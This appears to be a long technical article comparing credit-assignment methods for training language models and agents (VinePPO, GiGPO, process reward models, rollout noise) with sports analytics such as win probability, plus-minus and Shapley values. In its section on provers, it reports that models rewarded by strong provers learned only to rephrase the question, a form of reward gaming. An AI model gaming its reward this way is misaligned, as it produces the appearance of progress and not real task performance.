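In the first world, tool A always works and tool B works half the time, so choosing A over B is worth +0.5. In the second world, it is worth −0.5. The logs from the two worlds are identical, so even a million more runs would not distinguish them. Restoring the server a few times and trying the other tool would show which world the agent is in. The example is extreme because the agent's choice matches the hidden mode perfectly, but a milder version of the problem arises whenever an agent reacts to something the log leaves out.

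By this standard, Leverage Score is a model-based estimate rather than an experiment. Zhang views most process reward models similarly until someone checks them against reruns.

### Does rerunning the text restore the state?

A developer can feed a half-finished solution back to a language model and sample a different next step as many times as compute allows. VinePPO relies on this. It is probably the biggest advantage language models have over sports for credit assignment, since nobody can replay an inning with the same pitcher, wind and fatigue.

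The copy is not always exact, though. While a model writes, it stores numbers that it has calculated from the earlier tokens. If a developer feeds the text back in, the model recalculates these numbers, and the software may do the additions in a different order. The resulting tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the continuations then differ from that token on.

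In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect on school-level word problems. Where the model had been close to choosing a different token, Matteson compared the chosen token with the runner-up, usually by sampling four continuations from each. Matteson estimated the credit twice from the stored numbers and once from the text alone, using the same random seeds each time. In the main test, with a 7-billion-parameter model, repeating the procedure exactly changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 15.1% of cases, and re-feeding the text changed it in 33.8%. Both rates fell to zero with software that always adds numbers in the same order.

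This should have little effect on training. Most changes were between zero and a small positive or negative credit, and only 3.9% of the re-fed estimates switched sign. With four continuations per token, a single different answer moves the estimate by 0.25. The errors also averaged about zero, so an update that combines many tokens should be nearly unaffected. The errors are a bigger problem for researchers who want to pick out the few "critical" tokens in a solution. When Matteson selected tokens with large estimated effects from the original and re-fed text, 68% of all the tokens selected were in both selections, compared with 84% for an exact repeat.

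To return an agent to an earlier turn, the developer has to restore a saved snapshot of the whole environment as well as the transcript. If the agent deleted a file at turn 3, feeding the transcript back in doesn't bring the file back. A test database can be restored from a snapshot, but a live website or an email that has already been sent can't.

### Who gets the credit for a lucky win?

Li and colleagues use a small example to test whether credit methods can distinguish skill from luck. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, one choice of last action wins and the other loses. On the luck branch, a fair coin flip determines the result, whatever the agent does. The policy picks every action at random, so it wins half the time on either branch.

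In a run that went down the luck branch and won, the last action had no effect, so it should get no credit. The table shows the credit each method's formula gives that action, calculated with the true probabilities and without discounting.

| Method | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Final result alone | 1 | 1 |
| Result minus average result | 1 − 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change in state value | 1 − 0.5 | +0.5 |
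| Hindsight ratio (HCA): how likely the action looks given the ending, divided by its usual probability | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 | 1, meaning "no change" |
| Result minus the average for runs with a similar future (CCA) | 1 minus 0.5 to 1 | 0 to +0.5, depending on how much of the luck the method recognizes |
| Chance of this reward after the action, relative to its usual chance (COCOA) | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 − 1 | 0 |
| Result minus what other actions would get with equal luck (QCA) | 1 − 1 | 0 |
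| Advantage | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| Same run and same coin, different action | 1 − 1 | 0 |

Win probability added corresponds to the third row, so it credits the last player to touch the ball with half a win when the team wins on a coin toss. GRPO corresponds to the second row if half the runs in its group succeed. Both would subtract the same half point after an unlucky loss, so the errors are noise that cancels on average.

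Li and colleagues report that only the advantage and their own method gave this action zero credit. According to the formulas for COCOA and QCA, those methods should also give it zero credit, and the paper's table of properties lists both as giving no credit to actions without an effect. If they failed in practice, it is probably because they have to learn the probabilities from data.

Their method, in the last row, replays a run in a simulator with different combinations of actions replaced, keeping the luck the same where it can. It then divides the difference in results among the actions using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. The simulator reuses an old random draw only if both the state and the action are unchanged. If the coin toss follows the last action, changing that action brings a new toss, so the action would still get some credit for a lucky win in that run. The training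 experiment avoids this because its luck branch gives its reward near the start, before the last action. We can only assume that the coin would have landed the same way after a different action, just as we can only assume that a ball would have taken the same bounce.

The first action is a harder case. Li and colleagues think it deserves more credit for leading to a win by skill than to a win by luck, and theirs is the only method tested that gives it more. Its advantage is zero in both cases. Zero seems defensible for training at this stage, because a policy that acts at random wins equally often on both branches. Once the policy learns the right last action, it wins more often on the skill branch, and the advantage of choosing that branch becomes positive.

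In training runs of 100 steps, several older methods matched or beat the new one when the rewards had no added noise. With noise, the new method beat all of them, and both REINFORCE and PPO failed. In a related task where only the first action mattered, the new method succeeded in every run, while REINFORCE succeeded in about 58% of runs and PPO in about 5%. These are toy problems without language models, and the method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states.

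### Progress under a different model

Who continues after the action is also a choice. When Baseball Reference values a triple by assuming average teams, those teams stand in for the team that hit it for the rest of the game. Similarly, *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) measures a language model's progress at each step by how much the step raises a second model's chance of success. This second model is called the *prover*. A *process advantage verifier* is a process reward model trained to predict this change.

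They needed a second model because the first one's progress adds no information. Outcome-based training already pushes each step in proportion to its advantage under the current policy, on average. Adding the same advantage as a bonus only makes the push larger. Their method instead credits step a in state s with

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

where π is the model in training, μ is the prover, and α sets the weight of the bonus. The first term is the model's own chance of success after the step, and the second is the prover's advantage. A good step in a failed solution can therefore still earn a positive bonus.

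The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails wherever it starts, and a very strong one succeeds even after a step that only restates the question, so in both cases the differences are close to zero. One way to adjust the prover's strength is to let the original model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right, which raises the chance of success from p to 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another.

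| Attempts (K) | After the first step | After the second step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The contrast doubles with four attempts and almost disappears with 32. Four also worked best in Setlur and colleagues' search experiments, ahead of two and 32. The prover and the model in training must also broadly benefit from the same steps, because the model may be unable to follow up a step that helps the prover. A weaker prover can be useful if it meets these conditions. When Setlur and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models, the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

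The researchers tested the verifiers on MATH problems in two ways. First, they used them to decide which partial solutions to extend. This was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model, and it needed between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation to reach the same accuracy. Second, they used the verifiers as dense rewards in training. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter models ended up about 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. Before this 2024 work, dense rewards of this kind had gained only 1–2%. The smallest model was the best prover for both, although the models in training soon overtook it.

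Setlur and colleagues cite potential-based shaping as inspiration, but its guarantee doesn't cover their method, because each step is credited with the prover's progress on that step and not on later ones. The model can therefore learn to take a step that works better for the prover over one that works better for the model itself. Rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it had worse results. With strong provers, the trained models learned only to rephrase the question, since each rephrasing left the prover almost certain to succeed.

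### Actions from the same state in different runs

Extra continuations take a lot of time and compute for agents, whose runs are long and whose environments may be hard to restore. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that avoids them by comparing actions from runs that have already happened. Like GRPO, it starts with a group of runs on the same task (eight in the paper's experiments). Many of these runs pass through the same state, such as a web page or room, and some visit it several times. GiGPO collects all the actions taken from each repeated state and compares how well they turned out.

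For each action it calculates the return, meaning the discounted later reward. The action's step advantage is its return minus the average return of all actions from that state. (GiGPO can also divide by the standard deviation.) The method then adds this to the usual advantage of the whole run:

A(action) = A(run) + ω · A(step)

Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1 without tuning it.

They illustrate this with a page of search results in a simulated shop. In one run, the agent clicks on the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks on the first item and buys it. In another run, it clicks on "next page" and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, clicking on the first item gets a return of 0.9, clicking on the second item gets 0.729 and clicking on "next page" gets 0. The average is 0.543, so the step advantages are +0.357,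 +0.186 and −0.543.

The right item gets more credit than the wrong one, but the wrong one still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from the mistake. Without the discount, both items would have a return of 1. The averages should become more informative with more visits to the page, but a group of eight runs often provides few examples of each choice.

The method nevertheless did well on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, and on WebShop, the simulated shop. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, for the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

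| Model and task | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 51.5 | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

Removing the step advantages lowered performance most on the harder tasks, and removing the whole-run advantage lowered it on all tasks. The extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute iteration. This small overhead probably explains some of the method's appeal. Researchers were still using it in 2026, for example in *State2State*.

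The comparisons depend on good matches between states. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the states recurred, partly because untrained agents go in circles. When no states recur, as in most written mathematics, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Even when an agent returns to the same page, its situation may have changed. If it remembers its earlier steps and has just come back from the wrong item, it knows something it didn't know the first time. It is then more likely to click on the right item and also more likely to succeed whatever it clicks on, so part of the credit for the click belongs to what it learned before.

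Feng and colleagues suggest grouping states that are similar but not identical, which would yield more comparisons. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes GiGPO with an explicit rule for which states count as the same. Baseball analysts face the same choice when they reduce every situation to 24 states. A looser rule gives them more data for each state but also mixes strong hitters with weak ones.

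## How accurate are the estimated chances of success?

When an action's credit is calculated as the estimated chance of success after it minus the estimate before it, the credit includes the errors in both estimates. Most plays and solution steps change the chance of success only slightly, so even small errors can be larger than the change being measured.

### One result for 56 plays

Football analysts usually estimate win probability by training a model on past plays. Each play is labeled 1 if the team with the ball won the game and 0 if it lost. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) used 229,635 first-down plays from 16 National Football League seasons. But these plays came from only 4,101 games, so about 56 plays share each result. If a team wins on a lucky bounce in the last minute, all its earlier plays are also labeled 1.

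How much this matters depends on the question. For a simple average over all plays, the usual correction is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the average number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. If an analyst wants to know how often home teams win, all 56 plays of a game give the same answer, so ρ is 1, the design effect is 56, and the 229,635 plays are worth 4,101.

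The value of a particular state is easier to estimate, because a game passes through many states and provides a little evidence about each.

### An artificial game with known answers

Nobody knows the true win probabilities in real football, so Brill, Yurko and Wyner invented a game simple enough that they could calculate these probabilities (*Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, 2025). The ball starts in the middle of a field with three positions and moves one step left or right on each play, with equal probability. When it goes off one end, the team attacking that end scores a point and the ball returns to the middle. The team ahead after 56 plays wins, and a coin toss decides ties.

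The true values can be calculated by working backwards from the end of the game. Suppose one play remains, the score is tied and the ball is next to the end that a team is attacking. Half the time the team scores and wins, and half the time a coin toss decides the game, so its chance of winning is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Repeating this calculation for each earlier play gives the value of every state.

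Brill and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 4,101 games each. They trained a win probability model on each dataset with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and compared its estimates with the true probabilities. They also varied how many plays came from each game while keeping the total number of plays the same. The errors were larger when more plays came from the same game and so shared a result.

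The plays from 4,101 games were worth about 128,000 plays from separate games, or 56% of their actual number. That is a big loss, but still far better than the worst case, in which each game would count as only one play. Keeping every play was also much better than keeping one per game. The percentage fell to 31% with half as many games and rose to 84% with twice as many. These percentages are rough. They imply that doubling the number of games triples the effective sample size, although it only doubles the number of independent results, so they must partly reflect how XGBoost behaves with more data. Brill and colleagues expect a smaller effective sample size in real football, which has many more states.

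The estimates were most biased early in the game. Large early leads are rare, and the result is still a long way off.

The researchers then tested whether the usual error bars would have shown an analyst how inaccurate the estimates could be. They used the *bootstrap*, which draws a new dataset at random from the old one (so some items appear more than once and others not at all), retrains the model on it, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the resulting estimates forms a 90% confidence interval, which should contain the true value 90% of the time.

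| What the bootstrap draws | Intervals containing the true value | Average width, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 |
| Whole games, then plays within each | 76% | 4.2 |
| The same, but only 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 |

Resampling single plays treats them as independent and makes the intervals much too narrow. Resampling whole games widens them, but not enough. One likely reason is that resampling can't reveal an error the model makes every time. The last version works only because the researchers tuned the 35% against the true values, which an analyst of real football can't do. Even then, the intervals contained only about 85% of true values near 30% and 70%, where games are still competitive.

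An average width of 6.3 percentage points suggests a typical error of about two points. An error that size hardly matters for a television graphic, but it is much larger than the 0.3 points the bunt was worth in the baseball example. It can also matter to football coaches, who must choose on fourth down between kicking and risking the ball on one more attempt. The analyst Ben Baldwin has called an attempt a "strong" choice based on an estimated gain of 3.6 points. When Brill and colleagues put bootstrap intervals around such gains in real football, far fewer decisions were clear than analysts had suggested.

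### Calibration and small differences

A value model is *calibrated* if its estimates match actual success rates. For example, 70% of the states it values at 0.7 should end in success. Calibration is often measured with the expected calibration error. To compute it, the estimates are sorted into bins, and each bin's average estimate is compared with its actual success rate. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of estimates in each bin.

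A value model can be well calibrated and still give useless credit to single steps. Suppose a language model is in a state worth 0.5, and its next step is equally likely to raise the value to 0.6 or lower it to 0.4. A value model that doesn't distinguish the two steps estimates 0.5 after both. Half of these solutions succeed, so the estimates are perfectly calibrated, and each is off by only 0.1. But both steps get zero credit instead of +0.1 and −0.1. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the error from such hidden differences *grouping loss*, and gives examples of accurate, calibrated classifiers with high grouping loss.

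A badly calibrated value model can still give accurate estimates of most changes between states. If it overestimates every unfinished state by 0.1, the errors cancel in every difference except the last, where the actual result replaces the estimate.

Value models can also show differences that aren't real. Robberechts, Van Haaren and Davis (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to In-Game Win Probability*, found an example in a popular American football model. For a tied game between evenly matched teams, it estimated a team's chance of winning at 50% with 5:01 left and 76.69% with 5:00 left. Any play that crossed this boundary would have changed its team's estimated chance by almost 27 points for no reason. Their own soccer model divides a match into 100 time frames and lets its weights change only a little from one frame to the next.

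More generally, process reward models tend to overestimate the chance of success. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of several such models with the success rates of rollouts from six language models. Their main reward model, from the Qwen team, had an expected calibration error of 0.10 to 0.28 on 500 MATH problems and 0.24 to 0.51 on the harder AIME problems, and almost all of the error was overestimation.

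One reason is that a reward model's input doesn't identify the language model that will finish the solution. Another is probably that the Qwen team filtered its labels with a judge that assessed whether steps were correct. A correct first step on a very hard problem should score high for correctness but low for the chance of success.

Park and colleagues retrained the reward model's final layer on rollouts, which brought the error on AIME below 0.10 for all six language models. The lowest error, 0.004, was for a model that solves fewer than 1% of these problems, so always predicting zero would have done about as well. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, also found overestimation and tried a different correction. It roughly halved the average error on AIME, but left errors of 0.30 to 0.42 for five of the six models. Their errors before correction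 (0.56 to 0.77) were much higher than Park and colleagues' for the same reward model, so the two corrections are hard to compare.

As Park and colleagues point out, picking the best of several solutions doesn't require calibration, because only the order of the scores matters. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, train a reward model on the order of the steps' values. Training on differences in value also requires the sizes of the differences to be right.

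### How noisy are rollouts?

Rollouts avoid the shared-result problem, since every continuation from a state has its own result. They are still a small sample, though. If the true chance of success is p, the standard error of an estimate from n independent rollouts is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and eight rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. The credit for a step is the difference between two such estimates, and if both states have p near 0.5, the standard error of that difference is √(0.18² + 0.18²), or about 0.25. A step that raises the chance of success by 0.05 will therefore often seem to lower it. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take 200 rollouts from each state.

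The errors in neighbouring steps' credit are also linked, because the estimate between two steps is the "after" value for the first and the "before" value for the second. If that estimate is too high by chance, the first step gets too much credit and the second too little.

The formula gives smaller errors near 0 and 1, but estimates of exactly 0 or 1 can be deceptive. In the rectangle problem, all eight rollouts succeeded after the shortcut. Putting p = 1 into the formula gives an error of zero, yet a state with a true chance of 0.7 would also produce eight successes in a row about 6% of the time. (Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards an average, makes such extremes less extreme.)

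*Math-Shepherd*, the early project that labelled steps with eight rollouts each, checked its labelling method against 160 steps of school-level solutions marked by hand. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels matched the hand marks 86% of the time, but agreement fell with more rollouts. A hard label needs only one success, so extra rollouts make a flawed step more likely to be labelled correct. If the completer recovers from an error 10% of the time, the step passes 34% of the time with four rollouts and 57% with eight. Soft labels, which record the share of successes, moved closer to the hand marks as the number of rollouts grew. However, the choice between hard and soft labels made little difference to the trained reward models.

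Those labels were for GSM8K, a set of easy word problems. With a sample of 160 steps, the 86% figure has a margin of error of about five points either way. The completers also worked better when they had trained on the questions they were completing, which isn't possible for new problems.

*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the errors in rollout labels to random variation, not bias. *SCAN* (2025) attributes them mainly to the limits of the model that completes the solutions. Both can be right, because the labels are unbiased estimates of how often that particular model succeeds. They can still be badly biased as judgements of the step itself, and more rollouts won't reduce that bias.

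Sun and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate based on the same rollouts varies less than the plain success rate. To improve on it, they also use the rollouts that already exist for the next step. The value of a state is the average value of the states that can follow it, so these rollouts provide a second estimate, and a weighted mix of the two is still right on average. In a simulation, the mix with eight rollouts was about as accurate as the plain success rate with ten.

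Sun and colleagues labelled 180,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step and trained verifiers with and without the mixing. Each verifier then picked one of 32 answers to each of 500 MATH problems. Mixing raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.8% with one base model, while accuracy stayed at 29.0% with another. They report that their results are statistically significant, but the gains are modest. Mixing also makes the labels less useful for assigning credit, because it pulls a state's label towards the value of whichever step happened to come next, which shrinks the difference that the credit is meant to measure.

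### Value networks against rollouts

PPO's critic learns from the final results of solutions, much as a football model learns from the final results of games. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with those of VinePPO, which uses nine rollouts per state. They estimated the true values from 256 rollouts per state, with a standard error of at most 0.03. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH.

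Across the experiments, the critic explained 70% to 90% of the variation in results, which is good by the usual measure. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same state, the critic did little better than chance at identifying the one with the highest true value for most of training. Using the rollouts usually identified the right one. As with calibration, a critic can explain most of the variation by predicting which problems are hard, without distinguishing better steps from worse ones.

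The share of the critic's estimates that were within 0.05 of the true value rose to 65% during training, while the rollouts' share was 70–90% throughout. The rollouts' figure somewhat overstates their accuracy. Nine rollouts can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of 0.5, because the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of their accurate estimates must therefore have been for states where success or failure was already nearly certain. Such states become more common towards the end of a solution, where the rollouts' errors shrank. The critic's errors grew there, perhaps because late steps resemble its training data less.

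VinePPO still trained better models than PPO. Even one rollout per state worked reasonably well, though three worked better and nine better still. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of steps, but a critic that consistently overvalues some kind of step pushes the model in the same direction every time. VinePPO's updates took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time for the larger model and one-third for the smaller.

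### Resampling whole problems

To get error bars, an analyst should resample whole games, and a developer should resample whole problems. The developer draws problems at random with replacement, keeps all the solutions, steps and rollouts that belong to each, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Measuring how much the value model itself would change with different data requires retraining it on each resample, as in the football study.

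Counting steps from the same problem as independent can greatly overstate the sample size. Suppose a developer tests a process reward model on 500 problems, with eight solutions per problem and ten steps per solution, for a total of 40,000 steps. If the errors on steps from the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 79 = 24.7, and the 40,000 steps give about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the same effect in ordinary tests of language models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

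More rollouts can't make up for too few problems. In Miller's example, the chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and answering each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score. Even unlimited repetition would remove only two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. When comparing two reward models, it helps to run both on the same problems and resample the differences, so that much of the variation in difficulty cancels.

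When Ma and colleagues split their data for training and testing, they kept all the samples from each question on one side, so that a model couldn't do well by recognizing questions it had already seen.

These methods are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and the two AIME exams in a year have only 30 problems in total. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard errors adjusted for groups can fail on small tests, and that a Bayesian model of the groups worked better.

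Language model developers can check their error bars in a way that football analysts can't. They could choose a few hundred states from different problems, run 256 rollouts from each, and count how often the error bars contain the resulting values.

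## How is a player separated from teammates and circumstances?

Even a perfectly accurate win probability model would measure only the value of each play, and in most sports several players contribute to a play. The result also depends on things none of them controls, such as the strength of the opponents. Analysts therefore need another calculation to work out each player's share of the value.

### Plus-minus

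The simplest method in basketball, *plus-minus*, doesn't evaluate single plays. It is the number of points a player's team scores while he is on the court minus the number it concedes. *Augmenting Adjusted Plus-Minus in Soccer with FIFA Ratings* dates the method to the 1950s. It is appealing because it includes useful work that nobody records, such as blocking a defender's path. Liu and Schulte's hockey model credits players only for recorded actions, which they name as a limitation.

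Plus-minus is flawed because it gives all five players on the court the same credit. Suppose four stars outscore their opponents by 12 points per 100 possessions when an average player joins them, and by 8 when a weak player does. The weak player's plus-minus is +8, which looks excellent, although he makes the team 4 points worse than an average player would.

*Adjusted plus-minus* tries to correct this. Wayne Winston and Jeff Sagarin invented it, and Dan Rosenbaum published the first detailed description in 2004. The analyst divides games into stints, which are periods without substitutions, and records the home team's margin per 100 possessions in each. The lecture notes *Lecture 5* give the model for stint i as

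Yᵢ = α₀ + (sum of α for the five home players) − (sum of α for the five away players) + εᵢ

Here α₀ is the home advantage, each player has a single coefficient α, and εᵢ is noise. Ordinary regression finds the coefficients that minimize the squared errors. In the example, the weak player's coefficient would be 4 points below the average player's, because the other four players are the same in both line-ups.

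### Two players who always appear together

Suppose players A and B appear together in 100 equally long stints and never apart. After adjusting for everyone else on the court, their team wins these stints by an average of 6 points per 100 possessions. The data determine only the sum of the two players' coefficients, which is 6. Splits of 3 and 3, 8 and −2, or 100 and −94 fit equally well, and they still would after another thousand stints together.

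The full model has a similar problem even when coaches mix their line-ups. Every stint has five players on each side, so adding the same number to every player's coefficient doesn't change any prediction. Early analysts avoided this by treating everyone with little playing time as one reference player.

*Ridge regression* instead adds a penalty for large coefficients. It minimizes

Σ pᵢ · (Yᵢ − predicted margin)² + λ · Σ αⱼ²

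where pᵢ is the number of possessions in the stint and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If each stint of A and B has a weight of 1 and λ is 50, the quantity to minimize is 100(6 − a − b)² + 50(a² + b²). The answer is 2.4 for each player. They get equal shares because an equal split has the smallest sum of squares, and the total is below 6 because the penalty pulls both towards zero. If their true values were 8 and −2, the estimates would be the same.

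Suppose A also plays ten stints without B, and the team wins those by 8 points. Ordinary regression then gives 8 for A and −2 for B, while ridge regression gives 3 and 2. Keeping the estimates closer together is sensible if ten stints are very noisy and few players differ by 10 points. But that is an assumption about players in general, and the data on A and B can't confirm it.

In *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, Sill (2010) explains that the penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any games, that players' values follow a normal distribution around zero. The λ that worked best with one season of data implies a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so about 95% of players should be within 6 or 7 points of zero. Because λ affects every coefficient, the course notes *Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus* advise analysts to report it with their results.

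Sill tested the method by fitting it to games through February 2009 and predicting the final margins of games in March and April. The table gives the typical error in points (the root mean squared error).

| Method | One season of data | Three seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the average home margin every time | 12.58 | 12.58 |
| Ordinary adjusted plus-minus | 12.76 | 12.01 |
| Ridge regression | 11.54 | 11.47 |

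With one season of data, the ordinary method did worse than ignoring the players altogether. With three seasons, ridge regression raised the share of variation explained from 8.8% to 16.9%, which Sill describes as nearly doubling the accuracy. The typical error fell by only about half a point. Individual ratings changed much more. In the one-season results, Steve Blake rose from the 22nd percentile to the 73rd.

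The ratings are uncertain. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander came first in *Lecture 5*'s example, but the 95% interval for his rank ran from 1 to about 51. That interval comes from resampling single stints, so resampling whole games might widen it. Nikola Jokić, a three-time most valuable player, was rated at 2.85, and his Denver teammate Christian Braun at 2.83. Braun may have been that good, but ridge regression also tends to give similar ratings to players who share the court a lot.

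### Adjusting for difficulty

In soccer, a player who shoots from close range scores more often than one who shoots from far away, even if he is no better at shooting. An *expected goals* model estimates each shot's chance of going in from circumstances such as distance, angle and the positions of defenders. A player's *goals above expectation* are his goals minus the sum of these chances. If he takes three shots with chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and scores once, his goals above expectation are 1 − (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7) = 0. Analysts of American football rate quarterbacks the same way, by comparing their completed passes with the number expected.

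Bajons and Kook (2025) show in *Rethinking player evaluation in sports* that such a total supports a valid statistical test of a player's skill if the expected goals come from a correctly specified logistic regression. This is because the total is then part of a standard test of whether the player affects the chance of scoring. Analysts usually prefer more flexible machine learning models, which predict better but don't provide this guarantee.

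Their solution adds a second model, which estimates the probability f that this player, and not someone else, would take a shot in these circumstances. The new metric adds up, over everyone's shots,

(goal − expected goals) · (X − f)

where X is 1 if the player took the shot and 0 if someone else did.

To see why this helps, suppose a star takes 50 shots from one spot and scores 10, while other players take 50 from the same spot and score 5. The overall rate is 0.15, and f is 0.5. Both metrics give the star +2.5. Now suppose the expected goals model learned mostly from weaker shooters and estimates 0.10. The star's ordinary total doubles to 10 − 5 = +5. The new metric still gives +2.5, because the same error applies to all 100 shots and X − f adds up to zero over them. (If the question is how many more goals he scored than the others would have from his shots, 5 is the right answer. The original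 baseline was lower because it included his own shots.)

The test remains valid when both models are somewhat inaccurate, as long as the product of their average squared errors shrinks faster than 1/N, where N is the number of shots. The test also requires every kind of shot to have some chance of coming from the player and some chance of coming from others. If only one player ever attempts a certain shot, nobody can separate his skill from the shot's difficulty.

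Bajons and Kook applied both metrics to 728 players from the 2015–16 season in five European leagues. The results were highly correlated, so the main benefit is the confidence intervals. The top ten players all scored significantly above zero, but Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo, both in the top 60, did not. Bajons and Kook did not correct for testing so many players, and about 36 would pass a test at the 5% level even if none had any special skill.

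The researchers also added 2,499 of Messi's career shots and compared expected goals models trained on different parts of the data. The ordinary totals changed much more between models than the new ones did, and were highest with a model trained only on players who rarely shoot, as in the example.

### Splitting a pass between players

Public data on American football don't show who was on the field, which rules out plus-minus. Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz (2019), in *nflWAR*, therefore divide each play among the players named in the record. For a pass, the model is roughly

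value of the play = quarterback + receiver + opposing defence + circumstances + noise

The value is the expected points or win probability added. The circumstances include home advantage and whether a defender hit the quarterback.

This is a *multilevel model*. It assumes that quarterbacks' effects follow one normal distribution and receivers' another, and it estimates each distribution's width. In effect, it is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each group, estimated from the data. Estimates for players with few plays shrink the most towards their group's average. If the noise in one play has 100 times the variance of quarterbacks' true effects, the model keeps about 80% of the measured difference from the average for a quarterback with 400 passes, and 20% for one with 25.

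Yurko and colleagues fit one model to the value a pass gains in the air and another to the value gained after the catch. The passer, receiver and defence share the credit in both. An incomplete pass enters both models at its full value, which rewards accurate passers, but the credits then no longer add up to the value of the plays. For runs, the runner, the defence and the blockers share the credit. The model represents the blockers by their team and the gap the runner went through.

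Quarterbacks' wins above replacement in 2016 and 2017 had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.48 for passer rating, a traditional statistic. But wins above replacement are a total and passer rating is an average, so some of the consistency may come from playing time. The model also can't separate a quarterback's contribution from those of his linemen and coaches, who often stay the same from one year to the next.

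### Shapley values

These regressions add up separate effects, but players can be worth more or less in combination. Suppose a shooter is worth 6 points to a team alone and 12 with one or both of two passers, who are worth nothing without him. A player's *Shapley value* is the amount he adds when he joins the team, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join.

| Order of arrival | Shooter | Passer 1 | Passer 2 |
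|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter, passer 1, passer 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Shooter, passer 2, passer 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Passer 1, shooter, passer 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Passer 1, passer 2, shooter | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Passer 2, shooter, passer 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Passer 2, passer 1, shooter | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **10** | **1** | **1** |

The shares add up to the team's 12 points, interchangeable players get equal shares, and a player who never changes the result gets nothing. No other rule meets these three conditions and also makes each player's shares from two games add up to that player's share from the games combined.

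A simpler rule is to remove one player at a time and credit that player with what the team loses. Here, both passers would get zero because each can cover for the other, even though the team would lose 6 points if both were removed.

Shapley values require a value for every subset of players, which means 8 subsets for three players and 1,024 for the ten on a basketball court. No team plays with only one or two players, so analysts have to estimate most of these values, for example by assuming that average players fill the empty places. For A and B, the data lack the values the formula requires for each player without the other.

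*Deep Reinforcement Learning for NBA Player Valuation*, which Jenkins presented at a 2026 conference, combines Shapley values with temporal-difference learning, which trains each estimate of the chance of winning towards the next one. Jenkins reports that the method predicts better and is more stable than regularized plus-minus. According to a newsletter summary of the same title (Basketball AI News, 2026), the rankings settled after 67% fewer possessions, and predictions of the margin improved by 23% over logistic regression.

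Neither comparison shows that the credit goes to the right players. Logistic regression is an odd baseline for predicting margins because it is normally used for yes-or-no outcomes. Stronger shrinkage can make ratings more stable without making them more accurate, since a method that rated every player at zero would be perfectly stable.

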